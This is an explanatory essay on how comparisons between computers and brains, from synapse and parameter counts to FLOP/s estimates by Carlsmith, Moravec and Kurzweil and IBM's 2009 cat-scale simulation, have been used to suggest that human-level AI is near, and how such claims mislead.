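# How Comparisons Between Computers and Brains Are Used to Suggest That Human-Level AI Is Near

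## What can be counted in a computer and in a brain

A capacity comparison sets a quantity measured in a machine beside one measured or estimated in a brain. Scientists, companies and commentators have made such comparisons for about fifty years, usually to suggest that human-level artificial intelligence (AI), a system that can do the mental work people do, is close. The machine quantity may be the size of an AI model, the number of nerve cells in a simulation, how much arithmetic a computer does each second, or how much energy it uses.

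In *AI versus the human brain*, Stone (2024) counts about 600 trillion connections between nerve cells in the human brain. He calculates that this is about 300 times the number of connections in GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023.

A full comparison has three steps. Someone picks a quantity in the brain, picks a quantity in the machine, and infers from the two what the machine can do or when a better one will arrive. Stone declines to take the last step. He doubts that competence is purely a matter of size, and points out that a bee performs complex tasks with only around 100,000 nerve cells. But a reader can easily take it for him. Suppose that AI models grow tenfold every two years. Then a gap of 300 closes in about five years, and human-level AI seems to have a date. Neither count supports that date. It depends on an unstated premise, that a machine with as many connections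 as a brain will have a brain's capabilities. (Capability here means what a system can do, shown by its performance on tasks, as opposed to its size or speed.)

Hype is a claim that leads its audience to expect more than its evidence supports, even if every statement in it is true. Capacity comparisons seldom need a false statement to do this. Several defensible numbers exist for the brain and several for most machines, so a speaker who wants a particular ratio can often find a pair that yields it and leave out the rest. The audience then expects too much because it doesn't know that another defensible pair would have given a ratio a thousand times smaller. A speaker can also mislead an audience unintentionally, since many people have only ever seen one number for the brain.

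### Neurons, synapses and parameters

The human brain contains about 86 billion neurons, cells that specialise in sending and receiving signals, and about as many cells of other kinds. A neuron receives signals through dendrites, which branch out from the cell body. If the voltage across its membrane passes a threshold, the neuron fires, sending a brief electrical pulse, or spike, down a long fibre called the axon. The axon's branches meet other neurons at junctions called synapses. A spike that reaches a synapse can release chemicals that push the receiving cell's voltage up or down, making it more or less likely to fire. Neuroscientists often sum up the expected size of this push in one number, the synaptic weight.

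Artificial neural networks, on which most current AI runs, began as a simplification of this picture. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) traces them to 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the neuron as a logic device that is either on or off. Today's artificial neuron multiplies each input by a number, adds the results and passes the total through a simple function. The network's adjustable numbers are called its parameters. During training, a program runs the network on examples, measures the error, changes every parameter slightly to reduce it, and repeats this an enormous number of times.

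A parameter is like a synapse in that both govern how strongly one unit acts on another. But this likeness does not make one parameter equivalent to one synapse when the two are counted.

Developers normally freeze a model's parameters once training ends, whereas a synapse keeps changing while the brain uses it. Some of these changes fade within seconds and others last far longer. Synapses also form and disappear. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) cites a finding that over two weeks, adult mice lost and grew 3–5% of their dendritic spines, the small outgrowths on which many synapses sit.

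It is also unclear how many numbers it takes to describe a synapse. A parameter is one number, but a synapse has both a weight and a probability of releasing its chemicals when a spike arrives, which can be below 10% or above 90%. Some theorists model each synapse as a set of variables that interact at different speeds, partly to explain how a brain can learn new things without overwriting old ones. Carlsmith describes one artificial system built on this idea that had 30 extra variables for each synapse. If brains work like that, they store more numbers than they have synapses, perhaps tens of times more.

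A single parameter, however, may hold a more precise value than a single synapse does. Precision is the number of bits a computer uses to store each number, often 16 or 32 for a parameter. The estimates that Carlsmith collects for the information in a synapse's strength range from a quarter of a bit to about five bits.

Stone notes that the output of a typical artificial neuron depends only on its present inputs. A biological neuron's voltage and firing also depend on the inputs it received in the recent past. Two spikes that arrive together may make the cell fire when the same two spikes arriving further apart would not.

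One way to judge how much this matters is to ask how large an artificial network must be to stand in for a single neuron. *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (Beniaguev, 2023) reports such an experiment, which Beniaguev had published with Idan Segev and Michael London in 2021. They began with a detailed computer model of one neuron from a rat's cortex, the brain's outer layer. They fed random spikes into its synapses for more than 200 hours of simulated time, recorded the output, and trained artificial networks to predict it to the millisecond.

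The researchers first tried a textbook simplification of a neuron, which adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold. A network with a single hidden unit (one artificial neuron between input and output) could imitate it. Only networks of five to eight layers could imitate the detailed model accurately enough to meet the researchers' standard. The first to succeed had seven layers, each 128 channels wide, and took in the previous 153 milliseconds of input. Most of the difficulty came from the NMDA receptor, whose effect depends on the voltage that neighbouring synapses have produced. When the researchers removed it from the model, one hidden layer was enough.

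This evidence suggests that a neuron is much more than one artificial neuron, but the network imitated a simulation, and nobody knows how faithful such simulations are to living cells. The network's size is also an upper limit, since a smaller one might do as well. The network also had to meet a strict standard, which was to predict each spike. *Dendrites and Efficiency*, a 2023 review, describes earlier work in which Panayiota Poirazi and Bartlett Mel needed just two layers to predict a neuron's output, at a time when researchers tried to predict only its average firing rate. Researchers still disagree about whether the brain's own work depends on the exact spikes or on the averages. Carlsmith adds that it may take a supercomputer to predict a hurricane, but that does not mean a hurricane can do whatever a supercomputer can.

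### How many synapses there are

Even someone who accepts a one-to-one match between parameters and synapses has to choose an estimate of the number of synapses. Three estimates are widely used.

The lowest figure, 100 trillion synapses, comes from multiplying about 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil used it in 1999. Stone gets his 600 trillion from a newer count of 86 billion neurons and a higher average of about 7,000 synapses per neuron. The highest figure, about 1,000 trillion, appears in a 1989 estimate by the computer scientist Ralph Merkle and a 2018 talk by the neuroscientist Henry Markram. A standard textbook by Eric Kandel and colleagues gives a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, based on 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron.

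The number of neurons hardly affects the result. Nearly all the disagreement is about the average number of synapses per neuron, which is hard to measure. A synapse is less than a thousandth of a millimetre across, so it can be seen only with an electron microscope, and it starts to decay soon after death.

Stone's ratio implies that GPT-4 has about 2 trillion parameters. The brain's count is 50, 300 or 500 times larger, depending on which estimate is used. This tenfold spread is small compared with the differences discussed next, but it is enough to change whether AI is described as "far behind" or "nearly there".

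### Operations per second

Counting parts leaves out how fast they work, so many comparisons use speed. The usual measure is FLOP/s, the number of FLOPs done per second. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers stored in the computer's version of scientific notation. The figures are so large that people write them as powers of ten. For example, 10^15 is a one followed by fifteen zeros, or a thousand trillion. Each increase of one in the exponent is a factor of ten, called an order of magnitude.

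The same chip does many more FLOP/s at low precision than at high, so a speed quoted without its precision is ambiguous. Computers must also store and move numbers, and these tasks often limit performance more than arithmetic does. Eugene Izhikevich, who ran a large brain simulation, lacked the 10,000 terabytes of memory needed to store its synaptic weights, so his program had to work out the simulated brain's wiring again at every time step.

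Running a model and training it also take different amounts of computation. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, a network that labels pictures. It uses about 10^10 FLOP to label one image, but its training compute, the total number of operations used to train it, was about 10^19 FLOP, a billion times as much. Training compute is an amount, like distance, while FLOP/s is a rate, like speed, so dividing the first by the second gives a length of time. If a brain does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP/s, training ResNet-152 took as much computation as one brain does in less than three hours. But nobody learns to see in three hours, and ResNet-152 can do little except label pictures.

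Neurons do not perform floating-point arithmetic, so a brain has no FLOP/s to count. Researchers can instead estimate the FLOP/s that would be enough to do what the human brain does (a brain-compute estimate). The result depends heavily on how much biological detail a simulation has to include. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then both at Oxford, estimated that simulating a brain would take 10^15 FLOP/s if the model represented whole populations of neurons, and 10^43 if it represented the random behaviour of single molecules.

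### Carlsmith's estimate

The most thorough attempt to narrow this down is Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 survey for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. Carlsmith, who trained in philosophy, consulted more than 30 experts. He used four methods to estimate how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task that a human brain can, given the right software.

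The one he trusts most is the mechanistic method, which adds up the arithmetic needed to copy the signals that brain cells send one another:

Total FLOP/s = standard neuron signalling + learning + other signalling

Standard signalling has two parts, the effect of spikes at synapses and the process that determines whether each neuron fires. For the synapses, Carlsmith multiplies the number of synapses by the rate at which spikes reach each one and by the FLOP needed to represent a spike's effect. His low estimate is 10^14 synapses × 0.1 spikes per second × 1 FLOP, or 10^13 FLOP/s, and his high estimate is 10^15 × 1 × 100, or 10^17 FLOP/s.

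| Part of the sum | Low end | High end | What separates the ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spikes at synapses | 10^13 | 10^17 | Synapse count, firing rate, and whether a spike takes one addition or 100 operations |
| Firing decisions (10^11 neurons) | 10^13 | 10^17 | 100 FLOP/s per neuron for a very simple rule; 1,000,000 for detailed equations of the cell's electric currents |
| Learning | below 10^13 | 10^17 | Whether the changes are slow and rare, or cost up to 100 FLOP for each spike |
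| Other signalling | little | little | Slower, rarer or less precise than spikes, in his judgement |

Since the entries are so rough, he does not bother to add them up exactly and gives the total as 10^13 to 10^17.

Each input to the estimate can be disputed. Many earlier estimates assumed that neurons fire around 100 times a second. Carlsmith prefers a rate between 0.1 and 1, chiefly because spikes use energy. By one calculation, an average of 1.8 spikes per second would use more energy than the brain's whole supply. Using the old rate would raise the high end of the estimate by a factor of 100. The estimate also counts computation at a synapse only when a spike arrives. A simulation that updated every synapse each millisecond would need 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s before any further complications were added.

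The largest challenge to Carlsmith's range comes from the network that imitated one cortical neuron. He estimates that this network needs about 2×10^10 FLOP/s. If each of the brain's 10^11 neurons needs as much, the brain needs 2×10^21 FLOP/s, which is 20,000 times the top of his range. He takes the result seriously as a possible sign of hidden complexity, but is unwilling to rely much on a single study whose network may be larger than necessary.

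There are also reasons to think the range is too high. Neurons are noisy, and the brain seems to use many of them to represent one thing. Researchers have found that about ten variables can describe the activity of local networks of thousands of neurons. The method also gives far too high an estimate for a chip that people understand. The V100, widely used for AI in 2020, has about 2×10^10 transistors that switch about a billion times a second. Someone who didn't know its design might count each switch as one FLOP and estimate 2×10^19 FLOP/s. The chip actually does about 10^14, so the estimate is about 200,000 times too high. On balance, Carlsmith finds the arguments for lower numbers stronger than the arguments for higher ones.

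His functional method takes a part of the brain whose job computers can already do, more or less, and scales up. For the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, recent neural networks lead to 10^16–10^20 FLOP/s for the whole brain, while an older and simpler estimate by the roboticist Hans Moravec leads to 10^12–10^15. For the visual cortex, 

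## Moravec and Kurzweil: dating human-level AI by the brain's computing power

An estimate of the brain's computing power can be turned into a forecast by adding assumptions about how much a machine may cost and how fast computing gets cheaper. The roboticist Hans Moravec made his first forecast of this kind in 1974 and revised it for more than twenty years. Ray Kurzweil brought the same method to a much larger public in several bestselling books.

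### Moravec's estimates

In the early 1970s Moravec was writing programs that judge distance from a pair of images, as two eyes do. His laboratory's computer, a PDP-10, ran at just under a million instructions per second (1 MIPS) and was far too slow to keep up with a moving scene. He concluded that AI needed much faster machines. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought existing computers were fast enough and only ideas were missing.

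Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, describes how his forecast later changed. In 1974 he estimated the number of switching operations in the brain, compared it with switching in computer circuits, and got about 10^12 operations per second. The price of a transistor had been falling a hundredfold every decade, and Intel had begun to sell a whole processor on one chip. He thought a project the size of the Apollo program could link a million such chips in about ten years.

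By the end of the 1970s, Moravec could see that nobody would fund an AI project on the scale of Apollo, so he assumed instead that human-level AI would take twenty years and an effort like that of the American weapons laboratories. By the mid-1980s, even this looked unlikely. He then asked when computing power would be cheap enough that no special project was needed, and he estimated the brain's computing power from the retina instead of by counting switching operations.

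| When he made the estimate | Basis of the brain figure | Operations per second | Machine and price | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Switching operations | 10^12 | A million linked microprocessors, for a few billion dollars | About 1984 |
| Late 1970s | Switching operations | 10^12 | A supercomputer-class machine | Late 1990s |
| Mid-1980s | Retina, scaled up by neuron count | 10^13 | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
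| 1990s | Retina, scaled up by volume | 10^14 | A $1,000 personal computer | About 2030 |

Between the first row and the last, the estimate of the brain's computing power rose a hundredfold, but the price fell more than a millionfold, which changed the date more. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, wrote that the biggest supercomputers were already within a factor of a hundred of the brain's power, and that their successors ten years later would be more than powerful enough. He still did not forecast human-level AI for 2008, because he thought nobody would use a machine worth tens of millions of dollars to do what any person can do. He argued that human-level machines would make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000, which he expected in the 2020s. The same estimate of the brain's computing power therefore gives two dates about twenty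 years apart, depending on how much the forecaster thinks people will spend.

### From the retina to the whole brain

Moravec chose the retina because neuroscientists understand it well and because roboticists had written programs that do some of the same work. A human retina has about 100 million neurons. About a million of them send fibres to the brain, and each of these signals differences in brightness, across space or over time, in its own patch of the image. Moravec counted this as a million detections of edges and motion. Computer vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, and the retina seemed to process about ten images a second. The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. So:

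Retina: 1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 10^9 instructions per second

Brain: 10^9 × 100,000 = 10^14 instructions per second

The retina figure has an advantage over most brain-compute estimates because it comes from comparing a piece of tissue with programs that do a similar job. But Carlsmith objects that the retina does more than detect edges and motion; it also adapts to changes in lighting, for example. A program that only detects edges and motion may therefore use fewer instructions than it would take to match the retina.

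The step from retina to brain is shakier, because it assumes that a cubic millimetre of brain does as much computing as a cubic millimetre of retina. Moravec had earlier scaled up by the number of neurons, but switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. By the counts in his 1998 paper, the brain has only 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina, so scaling by neurons would give 10^12. Carlsmith derives a range of 10^12 to 10^15 from Moravec's retina figure, using scaling factors from a thousand to a million. He also doubts that the retina is typical of the rest of the brain.

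Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer would need about 16,000 instructions for each position, so it would have to run about 3 × 10^12 instructions per second to equal Deep Blue at chess. That is a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, and took the closeness of the contest as support for his estimate. The check is weak because nobody had measured what fraction of his brainpower Kasparov could apply. If Moravec's figure for the brain had been 10^15 instructions per second, one three-hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

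Moravec also warned that his estimate of 10^14 instructions per second is for a program that imitates the brain's neurons in groups of a few hundred, and that a finer imitation might need far more. His estimate works out to about 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron. The artificial network that Beniaguev and colleagues trained to imitate a single cortical neuron needs about 20 million times as many.

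To explain why a fast enough computer should become intelligent, Moravec made a separate argument from the history of AI. Between 1960 and 1990, computers became about 100,000 times more powerful, but AI laboratories were short of money and kept buying cheaper machines. The power available to a typical AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS, and the field seemed to make no progress. After 1990 the power available to each program doubled every year, and programs began to read print, recognise speech and steer cars across the country. In robot vision, 1 MIPS was enough to follow a white line, and 100 MIPS was enough to follow a road. Moravec inferred that software tends to arrive soon after the hardware that can run it.

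This is evidence that slow computers had held AI back, but it covers only a handful of tasks. Moravec also acknowledged that his data on vision faded out at around 10,000 MIPS, one ten-thousandth of the computing power he thought necessary to match a brain.

### Kurzweil's price curve

Kurzweil (2001), in *the Law of Accelerating Returns*, reached a brain figure by multiplication:

10^11 neurons × 1,000 connections each × 200 calculations per second = 2 × 10^16 calculations per second

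Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power is 200 times Moravec's, yet his date for human-level AI was earlier. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power around 2023. He expected the same amount to cost one cent by 2037, and $1,000 to buy the computing power of ten billion brains by 2049.

The difference comes from his price curve. Kurzweil plotted the speed that $1,000 would buy for 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. By his reckoning this speed had doubled every three years up to 1950, every two years up to 1966, and every year by 2001. He assumed that the doubling time would go on shrinking. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, gives the formula:

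Calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

It gives about 2.5 billion for 2000 and about 10^16 for 2023. The curve is so steep that, as Kurzweil himself pointed out, an error of several orders of magnitude in the brain figure would shift the date by relatively few years. This is true only if growth continues at that pace. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years instead of every year, each tenfold increase in the brain figure delays the date by almost seven years.

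Kurzweil gave separate dates for the hardware and for human-level AI. In an article in Scientific American (2008), he expected a $1,000 computer to match the brain's processing power by around 2020, and people to have largely mastered the software of intelligence by 2029. On the radio programme Science Friday, he said he had first predicted in 1999 that computers would be able to do anything a human can by 2029.

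Kurzweil's best-known date, 2045, is for what he calls the Singularity, a change so fast and deep that it breaks the continuity of human history. According to AI Impacts' reconstruction of his argument, *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, he seems to have got this date largely by extrapolating hardware and then guessing how much machine computation would be enough to disrupt society. The date depends at least as much on that guess as on the extrapolation.

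### Whether they picked figures to suit a date

The charge of choosing an estimate of the brain's computing power to get an attractive date doesn't fit Moravec well. In 1974 his colleagues thought his figure of 10^12 instructions per second absurdly high, and each of his later revisions raised it. By 1998 the largest supercomputers could do a few times that many, so if he had kept his first figure, he could have announced that computers had already matched the brain. Raising the figure also protected him from a failed forecast, but he gave reasons for each change. His date stayed near 2030 from the 1980s to the 1990s because computing was getting cheaper faster than he had expected.

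The case against Kurzweil is stronger. For the years from 2000 onwards, his 2001 projection counts the calculations that a neural network does at each connection instead of conventional ones. He estimated that they cost no more than a hundredth as much, which by his own reckoning brings the date forward by about six years. In 2005 he gave two figures for the brain, 10^16 to reproduce what its regions do and 10^19 to simulate each neuron and connection in more detail. His dates use the lower figure. With the higher one, his formula gives about 2031 instead of 2023. He disclosed both choices, but few people who heard the date would have known about either.

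The online essay *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’* also raises the suspicion that, for the book's other charts, Kurzweil picked technologies that had improved exponentially and left out the many that had not.

Kurzweil's most recent change is the hardest to defend. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he lowers his estimate of the brain's computing power to 10^14, a hundredth of the figure he used in 2005. He also reports that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing as it did in 2005, after inflation, and concludes that progress has kept to schedule. But his 2005 formula implies a gain of about 220,000 times by 2023, so computing had fallen behind his curve by a factor of about twenty. The lower brain estimate more than makes up for this shortfall, and he keeps 2029 as his date for human-level AI.

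This does not show that Kurzweil lowered the figure to keep the predicted date. Moravec had used 10^14 since the 1990s, and it is well within Carlsmith's range. But a reader told only that progress is "on schedule" will think the 2005 forecast came true, when its hardware part did not.

### Yudkowsky's objection and Platt's law

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who is best known for warning that it could destroy humanity, thinks the whole method is unsound, whichever figure goes into it. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, sets out his case as a series of imagined conversations with forecasters. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is another name for human-level AI.) He argues that its arrival depends on three things:

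- how much computing power is available
- how much people know about how to build a mind
- how much computing power it takes to build one, given what they know

Only available computing power has a graph that anyone can extend. As knowledge grows, the computing power required for human-level AI falls, and at some point it will drop below what is available. But nobody can say when that will happen without knowing how much is required now. Yudkowsky thinks the brain doesn't help much in estimating this, because it shows only how much evolution needed, using methods unlike any engineer's. He is confident that a human-level mind could run on less computing power than a brain uses, partly because chips can do billions of sequential steps per second, while a neuron can do about 200 at most.

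He also compares computing power to electrical power. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that human-level AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, so he sees no reason to conclude it from operations per second. This objection is weaker than it looks, because engineers could supply 20 watts long before AI research began. A shortage of watts therefore cannot explain why early AI was weak, but a shortage of computing power can partly explain it, as Moravec's history suggests.

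Yudkowsky then cites "Platt's law", a quip he credits to Charles Platt, that any forecast of human-level AI will put it thirty years ahead. If that were so, forecasters would be choosing dates that feel comfortable to predict, whatever their calculations. His main target was a 2020 forecast by Ajeya Cotra with a median date of 2050. Kurzweil's 1999 forecast fits the law exactly, and Moravec's from the 1990s fits it closely. Moravec's earlier forecasts do not, since he looked ten years ahead in 1974 and about twenty a few years later. Kurzweil also kept his date of 2029 for a quarter of a century, so by 2024 it was only five years away. The law therefore fits only two of these five cases from Moravec and Kurzweil well, which is weak support, but the argument about the three unknowns does not depend on it.

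Yudkowsky's essay says that Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children* predicted human-level AI for about 2010. Several readers replied below the essay that this was unfair to Moravec. The AI researcher Paul Christiano quoted the passage he took to be the source, in which Moravec expects a $10 million supercomputer to reach 10^13 operations per second before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to do so by 2030. Christiano read this as a forecast that AI would have large effects sometime between those years. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo found a prediction in the book that machines would surpass people in every important way within fifty years, or by 2038. The writer Gwern added that Moravec had treated cheap hardware as the point at which serious research could begin, and had not said how long that research would take. Yudkowsky answered that by 1998 Moravec may simply have been updating an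 argument that looked worse after ten years of experience.

Carl Shulman, another researcher who commented, thought Moravec's methods were "looking pretty good" given how hard the problem is. He granted that AI was years behind Moravec's forecasts, but said that AI was booming, that the boom depended heavily on computing power, and that it had come at about the amount of computing power Moravec had pointed to. Shulman also argued that hardware had contributed more to AI progress than growth in human research effort had.

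Christiano calculated that, with a modern chess program, someone could have won the 1995 computer chess championship on about a fiftieth of the winner's computing budget. Modern hardware would have cut the budget by far more than a thousandfold. But he noted that the comparison changes if the goal is to play at the standard of 2015, because the old programs would not get there on any realistic amount of hardware. Vanessa Kosoy made a similar objection to Shulman, asking whether a 1960s chatbot like ELIZA could ever compete with a modern language model, however large the chatbot was made.

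Hardware graphs help forecast AI because they show roughly when methods that need a lot of computing will become affordable. But predicting the year human-level AI will arrive also requires knowing whether anyone will have found the right methods by then, which the graphs cannot show.

### When the hardware arrived

Moravec's hardware forecasts have held up well. In 2004 Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured more than 10^13 operations per second. The machine reached that speed earlier and at a lower price than *Mind Children* had forecast.

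Nvidia's V100 chip, released in 2017, brought the next target, 10^14 FLOP/s, within a $10,000 budget. Carlsmith gives its price as about $10,000 in 2020. The chip reaches 10^14 FLOP/s only at 16-bit precision, and does about 1.5 × 10^13 at 32 bits. For $1,000, the date depends even more on precision. Nvidia's RTX 3080, a $699 gaming card released in 2020, has a peak of about 1.2 × 10^14 FLOP/s at 16 bits. Nvidia's first gaming card to reach 10^14 at 32 bits was the RTX 5090, which came out in 2025 at $1,999. Since $1,000 in 1998 was worth about $1,600 in 2020, the personal computer Moravec predicted arrived roughly ten years early if 16-bit operations count.

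Moravec might not have counted these chips, because they reach their 16-bit peak only when they multiply large grids of numbers. This is most of what a neural network needs but only a small part of what a general-purpose computer does. He drew the same distinction for Deep Blue, which he rated at 3 million MIPS for chess and only 1,000 MIPS for anything else.

Kurzweil's forecast was less accurate. In 2023 the fastest gaming card on sale, Nvidia's RTX 4090, cost $1,599 and performed about 3.3 × 10^14 FLOP/s at 16 bits. That is about a fiftieth of the computing power per dollar he had predicted in 2005.

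Nobody had a human-level AI running on a $699 graphics card in 2020, partly because the software didn't exist. Both forecasters knew that hardware would not be enough, and Kurzweil called it "a necessary but not sufficient condition". He thought the most promising way to get the software was to copy it from the brain, and expected that by 2030 robots the size of blood cells would be able to scan the brain from inside its capillaries. AI developers instead trained artificial neural networks on large amounts of data, so they needed computing power for training the networks as well as for running them.

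OpenAI, for example, used about 3 × 10^23 operations to train GPT-3, a language model it released in 2020. A single machine doing 10^14 operations per second would need about a hundred years to do that many. Training can also take far more experience than a person gets. AlphaGo Zero, a program made by the AI company DeepMind, played about 5 million games against itself to master Go. Someone playing ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play that many.

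Moravec partly anticipated this. In 1998 he expected manufacturers to train programs on computers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as those in their robots, then copy the results into every machine they sold. A computer 1,000 times as fast as his estimate for the brain could train GPT-3 in about five weeks. But GPT-3 was not a human-level AI, and there was no way to work out from his estimate how much more training one would take.

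The dates Kurzweil and Moravec gave for human-level AI, 2029 and 2030, have not yet passed, and AI systems in late 2026 can do so much mental work that it would be premature to call either date wrong. If human-level AI does arrive by then, however, its developers will have trained it in data centres that cost billions of dollars. Moravec expected human-level AI to wait for the $1,000 computer because he thought nobody would spend so much on a machine that does what people can already do.

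## IBM's cat-scale simulation and the Human Brain Project

Moravec and Kurzweil tried to work out when computers would match the brain's computing power. In November 2009, IBM announced something that sounded more concrete, a simulated network with more neurons and synapses than a cat's cortex. This kind of capacity comparison is especially easy to misread because a simulated cat brain sounds like something that would behave like a cat, whereas few people picture a mind when they hear "10^14 operations per second".

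### What IBM simulated

In *The cat is out of the bag*, Ananthanarayanan, Esser and colleagues (2009) reported two simulations run on Dawn, an IBM supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California with 147,456 processors and 144 terabytes of memory. One had 1.6 billion neurons and 8.87 trillion synapses, with wiring based on statistics measured in real cortex. The other had 900 million neurons and 9 trillion synapses, with simpler random wiring. By the figures the team used, a cat's cortex has almost a billion neurons and just over six trillion synapses.

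In the paper, the team said that their simulations exceeded the scale of a cat's cortex and that their program, C2, made efficient use of a very large computer. They did not say that the network could do anything a cat can do.

Dharmendra Modha, who led the work at IBM, published a long blog post on the day of the announcement. Modha (2009), in *Archives for 2009*, listed the simulations that had come before:

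| Date | Memory | Neurons | Synapses | IBM's description | Times slower than real time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2006 | 1 TB | 8 million | 50 billion | 40% of a mouse | 10 |
| April 2007 | 8 TB | 56 million | 448 billion | Rat | 10 |
| March 2009 | 32 TB | 200 million | 2 trillion | 1% of a human | 100–1,000 |
| November 2009 | 144 TB | 1.6 billion | 8.9 trillion | Cat | 100–1,000 |

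The number of synapses grew almost in proportion to memory, at 50 to 63 billion per terabyte. The animal named in each announcement therefore depended mostly on how much memory IBM's latest supercomputer had, and no discovery about cats between March and November made the cat-scale simulation possible.

When the team stimulated the simulated cortex, activity spread through its layers in a pattern that Modha called remarkably similar to recordings from real brains. At other times the network alternated between active and quiet periods, as brains do in sleep. In one film, the team stimulated the network with a pattern shaped like IBM's logo, and Modha warned viewers that it was not learning the logo. He also wrote that the cat-scale simulation "does not chase the rat", and that neuroscientists could not yet say how to wire up a system that thinks.

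The money came from SyNAPSE, a programme of the US military's research agency DARPA to build electronics that work more like brains. DARPA's long-term target was a machine with 10^10 neurons and 10^14 synapses, so IBM had a reason to report such counts besides impressing an audience. Modha wrote that the cat-scale run compared "very favorably" with DARPA's published metrics. IBM also had competitors, as DARPA was funding HP and the research company HRL to work on the same problem, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (2009).

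The day after the announcement, the team won a Gordon Bell Prize, which rewards achievements in high-performance computing. It won in the special category, for techniques that reach new levels of performance on a real application (Vu, 2009, *First Full-Scale Simulation of Cat-Size Cortex is a Gordon Bell Prize Winner*). The prize is good evidence that the programming was impressive, but the judges did not assess whether the network resembled a cat's brain.

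### From the paper to the headlines

In its press release, IBM (2009) called the work the "first near real-time cortical simulation of the brain" to exceed the scale of a cat's cortex. Modha wrote in a blog post that the computer took between 100 seconds and about 17 minutes to simulate one second of activity, and elsewhere in the post he gave a figure of 83 times slower than real time. Specialists may reasonably use "near real-time" this way, since earlier simulations had been far slower, but most people would take it to mean a short delay. IBM left the slowdown and Modha's warning about chasing rats out of the release and directed readers to his blog for details.

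Journalists then made the claim stronger. VentureBeat (2009) turned "near real-time" into "near-instantaneous" and said the computer's intelligence approached "the smarts of a cat". The Register ran the headline *IBM lab builds computerized cat brain* (2009), although the article accurately reported the slowdown and Modha's statement that he was not trying to make a system that behaved like a cat. According to TechNewsWorld's *IBM Researchers Go Way Beyond AI With Cat-Like Cognitive Computing* (2009), IBM said that computers that mimic the human brain were just ten years away. Modha had written only that a near real-time simulation at human scale might become possible in 2019, on a supercomputer with 4,000 terabytes of memory that could do 10^18 FLOP/s.

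Modha did try to prevent the misunderstanding. The Kurzweil Library's *IBM Cat Brain Simulation Dismissed as ‘Hoax’ by Rival Scientist* (2009) quotes him as saying before the announcement that the simulation was "really not as powerful as a cat's brain in terms of function". IEEE Spectrum reports that he corrected every journalist who interviewed him, telling them it was a "cat-scale" simulation and not a cat brain. But IBM had chosen to describe the network's size by comparing it to a cat's brain, and people could easily drop the word "scale".

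### Markram's letter

Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne (EPFL) in Switzerland, led Blue Brain, a project that was simulating a small piece of rat cortex in great detail, also on an IBM supercomputer. *Rival Scientist Calls IBM Cat Brain Simulation a Scam* (Burt, 2009) reports that on 23 November 2009 Markram wrote to IBM's chief technology officer, Bernard Meyerson, accusing Modha of deceiving the public. He sent copies to reporters. A copy of the letter that a reader posted online in 2012 contains six numbered objections.

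He began with the neurons. IBM had used "point neurons", which have no shape. The program treats each cell as a single point with one voltage, and every incoming signal acts on that voltage directly. A well-known model of this kind, by Eugene Izhikevich, keeps track of two numbers for each neuron:

v′ = 0.04v² + 5v + 140 − u + I

u′ = a(bv − u)

Here v is the voltage in millivolts, v′ is how fast it changes, I is the total input from synapses, and u is a recovery variable that pulls the voltage down after the neuron fires. When v reaches 30, the program counts a spike, resets v to a value c and adds d to u. A modeller can reproduce the firing patterns of many kinds of cell by adjusting a, b, c and d, but the equations do not describe how the cell produces those patterns. Blue Brain's programmers instead divided each neuron into hundreds of compartments with their own voltages, to follow signals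 along the dendrites.

Markram wrote that point neurons have no branches, no detailed ion channels (the molecular pores that carry a neuron's electric currents) and only trivial synapses, and that they miss "99.999% of the brain". He had not measured that percentage, but he was right that the model was very simple. Beniaguev and colleagues later needed a large network to imitate a single detailed neuron, which supports his point. But neither Markram nor Modha could say whether a brain needs all that detail to think.

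Markram next complained that such simulations were decades old. His own group had run tens of millions of point neurons as a test four years earlier, and he said that anyone with a big enough computer could run a billion. Acamedia's *Large brain simulations* recounts that Izhikevich had already simulated 10^11 neurons, about as many as a human brain has, though without synapses that learn. So IBM was not the first to simulate a large number of neurons, but Izhikevich's program needed about 50 days to simulate one second, thousands of times slower than IBM's.

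The letter is weakest in its criticism of the software. Markram called C2 "a hoax and a PR stunt" and listed existing programs that he said could do the same job. Ben Chandler, a doctoral student at Boston University who worked on a rival team's part of SyNAPSE, told IEEE Spectrum that he doubted other simulators could handle 147,000 processors. He was impressed that the workload varied by only 0.3% between processors. The team had won its prize for this achievement.

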